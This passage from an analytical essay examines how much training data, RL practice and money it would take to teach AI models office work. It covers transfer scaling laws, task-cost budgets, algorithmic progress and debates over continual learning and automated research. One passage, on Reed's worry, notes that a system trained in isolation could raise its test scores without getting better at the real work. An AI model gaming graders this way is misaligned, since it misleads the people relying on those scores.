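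Results also depend on the starting point and the choice of problems. On a hard maths contest, Cheng and colleagues' smaller model lost its lead over the original at 64 attempts, while their larger one stayed ahead throughout. Both sizes stayed ahead on zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pretrained model and improved its school maths results at both 1 and 32 attempts. When the model first learned from worked examples, RL improved only its reliability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that a carefully ordered series of problems often raised scores at both few and many attempts, while ordinary RL raised them less consistently at 256 attempts.

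The length of agents' tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the task in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, and 64 attempts give it about a 5% chance of at least one success. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. By the usual test the model has gained a new ability, but it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* describes a similar mechanism, in which training shifted the agent towards existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it found, and little from what it searched for.

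This kind of gain would still be valuable for office work, because many jobs are long sequences of familiar steps with little room for error. But it would not teach the model a rule it has never seen. RL can teach such a rule if the grader enforces it, for example by marking an attempt wrong whenever the model pays an invoice that is more than 2% above the purchase order. Someone still has to know the rule and build it into the environment.

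## How much data does a new domain need, and what does it cost?

The number of practice invoices a developer needs to train a model to match invoices depends partly on how often the model may be wrong. If a firm receives 500 invoices a month, a model that gets 90% of them right leaves 50 errors for someone to find, and one that gets 99% right leaves five. Testing for the higher standard also takes more data. A model with a true error rate of *e* gets *n* test invoices in a row right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The developer can more or less rule out an error rate of 10% when this probability falls below 5%, which takes 29 test invoices with no errors. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299.

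The number of practice invoices a model needs also depends on what it learned in pretraining, how much of its training in other domains carries over, and how much the cases vary. A firm with one supplier and one accounting package produces far fewer kinds of problem than a firm with two thousand suppliers in twelve countries.

### Pretraining as a supply of domain data

The first attempt to express pretraining as an equivalent amount of domain data came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used the programming language Python as their domain. They trained some models only on Python and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much extra Python the Python-only models would have needed to predict new code equally well. This amount, *T*, followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

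*T* = *k* · *F*ᵅ · *N*ᵝ

Here *F* is the amount of Python used to fine-tune the pretrained model, *N* is the model's number of weights, and *k*, α and β are constants fitted to the results. In one case, a model with 40 million weights was pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. It did as well as a model trained only on Python would have done with about 1,000 times as much Python.

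For English text and Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much Python therefore raises *T* by a factor of only about 1.5 (10^0.18), while a model ten times as large raises it by about 2.4. When domain data is scarce, most of what the model knows about the domain comes from pretraining, and adding a modest amount of data changes the total little. The advantage from pretraining shrinks as domain data accumulates. With ten times as much Python, pretraining multiplies the data by about 150 instead of 1,000.

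Related material helped, but less than Hernandez and colleagues expected. They extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3 trained on almost no Python. For that model, pretraining on English would help as much as about 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on a mix of half English and half programming languages other than Python would help as much as about 4.1 billion. They concluded that it is still much better to train on the domain itself where possible. They also found that small models trained on plenty of Python did worse if they had been pretrained on English.

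*T* measures how well a model predicts text, and Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether the formula would hold for RL. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, in which the prediction error *L* depends on the amount of pretraining *p* and the amount of domain data *f*:

*L* = (*G* + *A* · *p*^−α) · *f*^−β + *E*

More pretraining shrinks the term with *p* towards zero but leaves *G* unchanged, so only domain data can reduce the error that *G* causes. A high *G* means that general text prepares a model poorly for the domain. Measuring *G* for fields such as contract law or bookkeeping would give developers a rough idea of which fields most need new text, but not of how many practice tasks to build.

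RL has no equally well-established formula. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Its own laws predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but only in two game environments. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that predicted text better after pretraining also scored higher after RL, and models pretrained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Pretraining therefore seems to affect how quickly a model improves with RL compute as well as where it starts.

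### From one example to 10,000 times the compute

Some experiments have needed almost no practice data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training a 7-billion-weight Qwen maths model on a single problem raised its average score on maths tests by 17.8 points. Training on four problems worked as well as training on the full set of about 1,200. A small Llama model from Meta gained less.

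Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, tried small data sets on three kinds of puzzle. The puzzles involved counting numbers that meet certain conditions, finding structures in networks, and tracking objects that move and turn on a grid. The researchers trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on either easy problems or a mixture of difficulties, and tested it on a mixture:

| Training problems | Counting | Networks | Moving objects |
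|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.4% | 26.1% |
| 100 easy | 21.9% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| 500 easy | 44.2% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| 100 mixed | 44.2% | 29.1% | 56.6% |
| 500 mixed | 35.5% | 34.0% | 55.7% |

Training on 100 mixed problems more than doubled the model's score on moving objects, and worked as well as training on 500 easy ones for counting. It made no difference on networks, mainly because the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer. Larger sets did not always lead to higher scores because Bauer and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so the model practised each problem in a set of 500 a fifth as much as each problem in a set of 100. They ran each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

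Such small sets can work because the model already has most of the skill. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this with training sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. Qwen models, whose pretraining included a lot of maths, learned from few problems much more readily than Llama models did. When the researchers gave a Llama model further pretraining on maths text, it responded to RL much as Qwen did. This is good evidence that earlier training matters, because the researchers changed it directly. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 150 studies and reports. It similarly concluded that a few hundred examples can be enough if the model already has the skill, but that developers need larger collections to cover rare cases or several domains.

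At the other extreme, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that taking a model from 20% to 80% on a benchmark requires about 10,000 times as much RL compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he based this on two OpenAI charts of its reasoning model o1's scores on AIME, a maths contest. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL gain was roughly half as large, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, which is a factor of 10,000.

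The estimate is rough. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies a figure of about 4,300 rather than 10,000, although Ord found the larger figure broadly consistent with later models. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes. Developers have also probably made RL more efficient since o1. In another study, at a much smaller scale, an improved method raised scores more than twice as fast as GRPO. If the slope on Ord's chart doubled, the same gain would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times.

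### Tasks, attempts and compute

Ord's estimate does not contradict the one-problem experiment, because they count different things. The compute in an RL run is roughly a product:

compute = tasks × passes over them × attempts per pass × tokens per attempt × compute per token

A model trained on one problem may attempt it thousands of times, so Ord's figure doesn't mean that a domain needs 10,000 times as many tasks. A developer could increase compute 10,000-fold with only ten times as many tasks by also making ten times as many passes over them, with ten times as many attempts per pass, and letting each attempt run ten times as long.

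The two results also concern different parts of the learning curve. Li and colleagues describe this curve with a formula from earlier work:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

The score *R* starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling *A* as compute *C* grows, reaching half the possible gain when *C* equals *M*. The exponent *B* sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute if *B* is 1, but 6,561 times as much if *B* is 0.5. A small data set can therefore produce a large early gain even when the remaining gain requires far more compute. Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks mainly affects the ceiling, while the training method mainly affects how quickly the model gets there. On this view, if a model's practice invoices never include a partial delivery, more attempts at the same invoices will not make up for it.

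Developers can reuse tasks to some extent. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that when maths problems are scarce, performance depends mainly on the total number the model works through, counting repeats. Bauer and colleagues summarise the result this way: up to about 25 passes over the same problems work nearly as well as new ones. In office work, repeating 40 invoices 25 times might train a model to check every line, but it would see only the exceptions in those 40.

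Adding environments increases variety, but with diminishing returns. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no generated environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. In *ToolVerse* (2026), increasing the number of environments from 100 to 422 raised the score on one outside test from 35.0% to 37.5% and on another from 27.3% to 32.4%. Almost all of the gain on the second test came between 200 and 300 environments, which suggests that a few relevant additions may have mattered more than the total. *EnvFactory* beat larger collections with only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks.

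None of these experiments shows how many training tasks a model needs to do office work dependably. Surge AI's experiment with professional documents, described earlier, used about 150 training tasks per field. That made a clear difference, but three-quarters of the answers still failed at least one criterion. An estimate of 1,000 tasks for each kind of work is therefore plausible but has no direct support.

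### What a task costs

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. Copies of applications cost extra, from about $20,000 for a simple website to about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. A developer that wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much.

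Training on a task can cost more than writing it. The founders of Mechanize, the company behind the replication training proposal, estimated the amount in August 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that attempts would soon average 500,000 tokens. They priced these at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

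500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task

They assumed that a developer would use each task in five research and production runs, which brings the total training cost to $2,400 per task. They argue that it makes little sense to save money on a $100 task and then spend that much training on it.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a lower estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that the compute for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues' 320 attempts (five runs of 64) are within that range, but their estimate is higher because they put the cost of each attempt at $7.50. They use the price charged to customers, reasoning that the developer could have sold the same computing power. That is reasonable if the developer has more demand than it can serve, but otherwise it overstates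 the cost.

Mechanize also sells environments, so it benefits if developers believe that expensive tasks are worthwhile. Erdil and colleagues are right that a bad task wastes compute, but a high price doesn't guarantee a good task. They also predicted that the leading laboratories would move away from automatically generated tasks. Researchers elsewhere have continued to generate such tasks in large numbers. *EnvSched* (2026) lists several recent collections, including one with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios.

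Generated tasks are cheap, but many are unusable. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes starting with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 generated environments. About 2,000 remained after the developers removed tasks with no demonstrated solution and tasks that their model always or never solved. Each usable task therefore cost about five times as much as each generated task. This hardly matters if a task costs a dollar to generate, but if experts had written the tasks for $1,000 each, every usable one would have cost about $5,000.

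### What developers spend

Greenblatt also calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. $100 pays for about an hour of a software engineer's time. Builders can get more for the money by making many similar environments in one batch. Greenblatt thought a leading company could plausibly spend $1 billion, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on environments over the following year.

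More recent figures show rapid growth, but they combine environments with other kinds of training data. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report that the data supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models. By June, Mercor's monthly revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. In November, it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to its chief executive's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

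Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with them, but gives no separate figure for environments. Investors are also backing specialists such as Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated companies with their own email, support tickets and Slack threads. It has raised $40 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

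Compute still costs much more than data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, more than nine times Mercor's annual rate in June.

### A budget for computer-based work

These prices make it possible to estimate what it would cost to build practice tasks for most knowledge work. About 10,000 O*NET tasks pass the physical gate, meaning that they need no substantial physical work. Suppose that each needs 1,000 training tasks, that each training task costs $1,000 to write, and that training on it costs $480 in each of five runs. The total is

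10,000 × 1,000 × ($1,000 + 5 × $480) = $34 billion

Writing the tasks accounts for $10 billion of this and compute for $24 billion. The total is less than twice OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2026. Copies of applications would add relatively little. Even a separate $300,000 copy for every O*NET task would cost $3 billion, and many tasks could share one.

The total changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were:

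| Assumption | Writing | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10bn | $24bn | $34bn |
| 100 training tasks per O*NET task | $1bn | $2.4bn | $3.4bn |
| 10,000 training tasks per O*NET task | $100bn | $240bn | $340bn |
| Only one O*NET task in five needs its own practice | $2bn | $4.8bn | $6.8bn |
| 40 training tasks per O*NET task, with 25 passes over each | $0.4bn | $24bn | $24.4bn |
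| Ten training runs instead of five | $10bn | $48bn | $58bn |
| Developers replace 20% of the tasks each year for five years | $20bn | $48bn | $68bn |
| Each O*NET task contains ten distinct kinds of work | $100bn | $240bn | $340bn |

Strong transfer would cut both costs, though the earlier experiments don't show how strong it is. Repeating the same tasks cuts only the writing cost, because the model still makes the same number of attempts. Using the tasks in more runs raises the total compute bill, but the cost per run falls from $6.8 billion to $5.8 billion because the developer pays for the writing only once. If an exclusive task costs $1,000, developers willing to share tasks could each pay $200 to $250 per task, which would cut each developer's writing bill to between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

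Upkeep is expensive because tasks stop being useful. Tax rules and software change, and a model learns little from a task it has mastered. Redwood Research also expects environments to become obsolete eventually, though the table's rate of 20% a year is a guess.

The cost of variety within a single O*NET task is probably the easiest to overlook. The same wording, such as "Prepare reports", can describe different work in different occupations, and even within one occupation the work can differ by industry, software and country. If each O*NET task contained ten kinds of work, and each kind needed 1,000 training tasks, the total cost would rise to $340 billion.

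Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. If only one O*NET task in five needs its own practice, and 100 training tasks are enough for each, the total is $680 million. If each O*NET task contains ten kinds of work and developers replace a fifth of the training tasks every year for five years, the total is $680 billion. This thousandfold range comes from transfer, variety, upkeep and the number of tasks needed, which matter much more than the price of a task. The cost of compute is also uncertain. At Greenblatt's range of $10 to $1,000 per task, it would be between $0.1 billion and $10 billion in the starting case, instead of $24 billion.

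The starting case also requires a lot of skilled labour. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If the same share of the $1,000 for each task went to experts at $100 an hour, it would buy just under seven hours of expert time. Ten million tasks would then take about 67 million hours, or a year's work for about 33,000 people. They would also need managers to check their work.

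If much of the variety lies in the habits of individual firms, AI laboratories could not cover it however much they spent, because they would not know each firm's rules. Foody expects companies to do this part themselves, by training open models on their own work for a fraction of what the leading laboratories spend. Mercor sells that service, so this is partly a sales pitch. At $1,000 per task, a firm that wanted 100 training tasks for each of 50 jobs would pay $5 million before buying any compute. A large bank could afford that, but a small furniture wholesaler could not.

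## Can better algorithms make up for missing data?

The furniture wholesaler would not need 100 training tasks for each job if a model could learn it from a week's invoices and a few corrections, as a new clerk does. Learning algorithms keep improving, but people use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. Usually they mean that a model needs less computing power to reach the same score. The wholesaler needs better sample efficiency, which means that a model needs less data or practice to reach the same level of skill.

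Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for training without reducing the data needed, or the reverse. If engineers halve the computation for each practice attempt, training gets cheaper, but the model still needs just as many invoices. If the model instead generates a thousand variations on every real invoice and trains on those, it may need fewer real ones, but computing costs rise.

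### Less computing power for the same score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the computing power behind a given level of capability has fallen. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed a simple relationship:

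*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability on this scale, *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, and *k* is how much capability rises with more of them. Everything else, including the quality of the data, goes into *b*. To estimate *k*, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so each year the computation for the same capability fell by a factor of

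e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on *k*. Using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher range, 16× to 60× per year, for how quickly developers become more efficient at matching a capability that someone has already reached. One reader objects in a comment that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computing power, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

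In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though outsiders had typically assumed more. Overestimating *F* in Ho and colleagues' formula makes *b* look too low, so corrected figures for models like these would imply faster algorithmic progress.

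Part of the measured gain from better algorithms comes from growth in computing power. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the gain in pretraining came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the other innovations in the study gave a small benefit that did not grow with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this probably distorts AI companies' own figures only slightly, because they are likely to measure progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. Even in his hypothetical yearly comparison, where training computation triples, holding computation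 fixed lowers the gain only from about 3.3 to 2.5.

### Better algorithms or better data?

The term *b* does not distinguish a better training method from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He finds few recent algorithmic changes that made a large difference. The main ones are RL on tasks with checkable answers and "mid-training", an extra stage between pretraining and RL. Both depend on having the right data.

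Epoch AI finds this plausible and points to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. But the usual calculations leave out the computation used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues still found rapid progress after excluding distilled models, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

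The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the claim more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the oldest data to the newest cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut computation by a factor of about 44, or slightly less than a factor of two per year.

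That is well below six, probably in part because the experiment left out RL and used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run. Small models may also gain more from carefully chosen text because they have less capacity. Patel and Han think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models cannot detect. They did not test synthetic data.

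If better data did produce much of the progress, developers cannot count on similar progress in domains where they have little data to improve. Developers who filter the internet more carefully will find better explanations of the three-way match, but they will not find the wholesaler's correspondence with its suppliers.

### Why these figures don't measure learning in a new domain

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 insurance tasks and trains a model on them. The model may then need less computation than its predecessor to reach a given score on an insurance benchmark. That would count as algorithmic progress in all of these estimates, but the improvement came from more data, and the model's sample efficiency may not have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards subjects such as maths and reasoning, for which developers have provided plenty of training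 material.

Ho and colleagues tried to work out how much of the gain from better algorithms came from using data more efficiently and how much from using a model's weights more efficiently. According to Epoch AI, most of it seemed to come from data efficiency, but small changes to the calculation could reverse the result. Even a firm answer would apply only to predicting general text.

A proper test would give an old model and a new one the same 50 practice tasks in a field neither has trained on, then compare how much they improve. The researchers would probably have to invent the field's rules, since the newer model might otherwise do better just from having trained on more text. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an article from Forethought, a research group that is optimistic about better algorithms, says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of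 training has improved. It estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In his September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected better RL environments to contribute a lot to AI progress, but not to push it above its existing pace. He was arguing against some people who expected a jump in capabilities once developers replaced their crude early environments with good ones.

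Greenblatt reasoned that steady progress has always come from many separate advances, most of which felt like breakthroughs to the people involved. Without new ones, progress would have slowed. Developers were already buying better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so those purchases had contributed to the trend. Moving more staff to environments would also take them away from other work that was nearly as useful. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, large-scale pretraining. He estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective computing power was equivalent to only about half a year of ordinary progress.

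Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Progress has since sped up further at the two leading American laboratories. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures on how well 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested before any RL, predict a sample of OpenAI's own code. Prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses the evaluation group METR's investigation of Anthropic and concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic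 acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

Greenblatt's general expectation of steady progress therefore looks wrong. His narrower claim about environments has held up better, because neither result is evidence that environments were the cause. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, and Anthropic's threshold concerns AI doing AI research. AI systems may, however, be helping to build environments as part of that research, and *Echoverse* suggests they are getting good at it sooner than Greenblatt's guess of about three years.

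These trends provide little evidence about coverage. OpenAI tested its models on code, which has unusually good data, and an index of average capability can rise quickly while fields without environments hardly improve.

### Why build in skills one at a time?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) sees the market for RL environments as a sign that developers do not expect their models to learn on the job soon. Patel points out that people do not rehearse every program they might ever use before starting work, and argues that training models in advance to use Excel or make slides is pointless if they will soon learn as people do. If they won't, Patel concludes, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work is not close.

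Patel's best example is a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-recognition problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that any job contains many small tasks like this one. Building a training set for each task would cost more than it saved, while a new employee can learn such tasks from a few corrections.

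Patel considers two objections. One is that developers need RL only to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn efficiently. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied researchers for decades. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, yet developers pay for that training too. The other is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it at every firm. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs also require many company-specific skills.

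The biologist example is a better argument than the spending. A set of environments that costs $10 million and brings in an extra $8 million a year would pay for itself in 15 months, so a developer might buy it even while expecting models to learn on the job within two years. The training may also be a necessary first step toward learning on the job. Patel himself writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that RL has made models competent enough to start getting real experience.

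Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* includes replies to an earlier essay in which Patel made a similar case. Greenblatt argues there that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like an RL update. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put even odds on human-like learning at work by the end of 2028. Patel had said 2032, but Kokotajlo expects automated programming to speed up research. He imagines a crude early version in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on its recent work.

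Mowshowitz thinks users can achieve a lot without changing the model, for example by giving it more background or leaving comments that explain past decisions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. Which of them is right depends on the task. The wholesaler can easily write down that differences under 2% may pass, but the biologist probably cannot write down everything that makes a dot look like a macrophage.

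### How a model could learn on the job

Current models already learn within a session from their context, the text they are given to work with, but this takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that a 70-billion-weight Llama model stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens of office correspondence would take up 320 gigabytes. The same model's weights store only 0.075 bits for each token of training data, about 35 million times less. Lasting knowledge therefore has to be compressed into the weights.

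Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, has so far needed huge numbers of examples. The coding tool Cursor keeps training its edit-suggestion model on data about which suggestions programmers accept. That model handles more than 400 million requests a day. A firm with 500 invoices a month would take about 67,000 years to produce as many examples as Cursor gets in one day.

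**On-policy self-distillation** is a way to move what a model learned in one session into its weights. Suppose that the model works at the wholesaler for a week. On Monday the purchasing manager explains that one supplier always sends chairs in two lots, so the clerk should wait for the second lot before querying a shortage. The training then has four steps:

1. The software sets up two copies of the model. The "teacher" has the whole week in its context, and the "student" does not.
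2. The student attempts a task, such as deciding what to do about thirty-eight chairs from that supplier.
3. At each token of the student's attempt, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common way to measure the gap at one position is

gap = Σ *S*(*v*) log [*S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*)]

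where *S*(*v*) and *T*(*v*) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token *v*, and the sum covers all tokens. If the student gives "wait" 0.1 and "query" 0.9, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is about 1.15. Where both copies agree, as they might on the supplier's name, the gap is zero and that position calls for no change.

This method needs no grader, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions instead of a score. It also provides information at every token, whereas ordinary RL gives one score for the whole attempt. Training the student to reproduce the week's transcript would be simpler, but most of the training would go toward memorising what everyone wrote instead of learning the few things that matter.

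The student can learn only what the teacher picked up from the week's work, including any mistakes, so if the manager was wrong about the two lots, the student will be too. The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful after the student makes an early error, because the rest of the attempt follows a path the teacher would not have taken. One proposed remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onward. Patel supports the method by explaining how it works, not with test results. A company would need to know how well a model keeps its older skills after a year of weekly updates.

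Patel also describes **dreaming**, which he considers much more speculative. The model would build its own simulation from what it has seen at work, perhaps a copy of the wholesaler's accounts with imaginary suppliers. It would write practice tasks, attempt them many times and update its weights to favour whatever worked. The model could then get a lot of practice from a little real experience.

The best evidence for dreaming comes from video games. According to Patel, a model called EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For each step in the real game, it plays dozens of games in a simulation it has learned. It is more sample-efficient than the novice if only real experience counts, but it uses far more computation. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. A model that has seen only two emails from a supplier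 would have to guess how the supplier behaves in a dispute, so it could become very good at handling disputes in its simulation without learning to handle the real supplier.

### Could automated research supply the other domains?

AI systems might invent better methods than these once they can do AI research themselves. But even a model that needs a thousand times fewer examples still needs some. Reed argues that better methods still would not make AI systems good at most other work, because the data for it will not exist until companies use AI systems across the economy.

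Forethought replies that developers do not have to rely on today's algorithms. In its scenario, automated researchers improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. The researchers find an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and developers then collect those examples. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the model would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

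Forethought does not claim that a model can learn a job from nothing. The disagreement is about how much real-world data the model would need, and whether a developer could get it before putting AI systems to work. For ordinary office jobs, recording seems feasible. Paying 1,000 people a bonus of $10 an hour for four months, or about 690 working hours each, would cost about $7 million per job, or $3.5 billion for 500 jobs. Reed acknowledges that a developer could pay workers to wear cameras, but expects this to be slow and expensive. The cost looks manageable next to what developers already spend, but getting permission may be harder, as Meta found when it recorded its own staff.

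**Would the algorithm work outside the data centre?** Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new domains, although trained models transfer poorly. A model trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The Transformer was designed for text and now also works on images and sound. People can learn modern physics even though human learning evolved among hunters.

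The two AI examples show that an algorithm can work in many domains, but not that it can do so with little data in each. AlphaZero played millions of games to learn chess, and Transformers need large collections of images. Human learning is the only one of these examples that is both general and efficient. It proves that such an algorithm is possible, but is little help in predicting how soon anyone will find one.

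Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a good continual-learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Forethought proposes developing one on maths and code, then testing it on unfamiliar software such as specialist accounting packages, old government computer systems and the online game World of Warcraft. That would be a demanding test of whether the algorithm can learn new digital tasks, but weaker evidence about work such as advising a client, where a program cannot check the result.

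**Could simulation replace the data?** Reed mainly worries that an isolated system would improve its scores on tests without getting better at the work. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the software test SWE-Bench. Forethought answers that developers will have some real tasks to check against, and plenty of information about others. For invoice matching, a modest number of real cases might be enough to reveal a simulation's errors. A simulated election campaign would be much harder to check, because real elections are rare and differ from one another.

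Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some information comes only from markets. Prices and sales reveal what millions of people want, and that information does not exist until they act. If the wholesaler designs a new chair, no archive contains data on how many people will buy it at $200. A better algorithm could learn more from the first week's sales, but only once those sales have happened.

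This is a real limit, but it applies to people as well. The wholesaler's manager also has to put the chair on sale to find out. Reed's argument therefore works best against the idea that an AI system could leave the data centre already better than everyone at business or politics. It is a weaker argument against AI doing the jobs that people do now, which is what Forethought mainly discusses. Reed compares such a system to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a complex board game in which his careful plans collapse as soon as other players start moving. But people get better at games like this after playing a few times, and Forethought expects AI to match that kind of learning.

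**Can a poor learner discover how to learn?** Forethought expects the first automated researchers to be much less sample-efficient than people and to make up for it with numbers, speed and knowledge. Patel's objection to relying on automated researchers applies here too. A reader of Forethought's article adds that good research judgement may depend on learning quickly from a few results, especially when the field keeps changing. If so, efficient learning might have to come before the explosion that is supposed to produce it. Today's models already contribute to AI research without learning efficiently, which counts against the strongest version of this objection, but speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing their judgement.

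### How long would the delay be?

Forethought concedes that missing data would slow things down at each stage:

| Stage | Missing data | Forethought's view |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Examples of good research judgement | Could cause a significant delay |
| Rapid improvement inside a data centre | Human writing about new methods, and examples better than the best human work | Unlikely to more than double the time |
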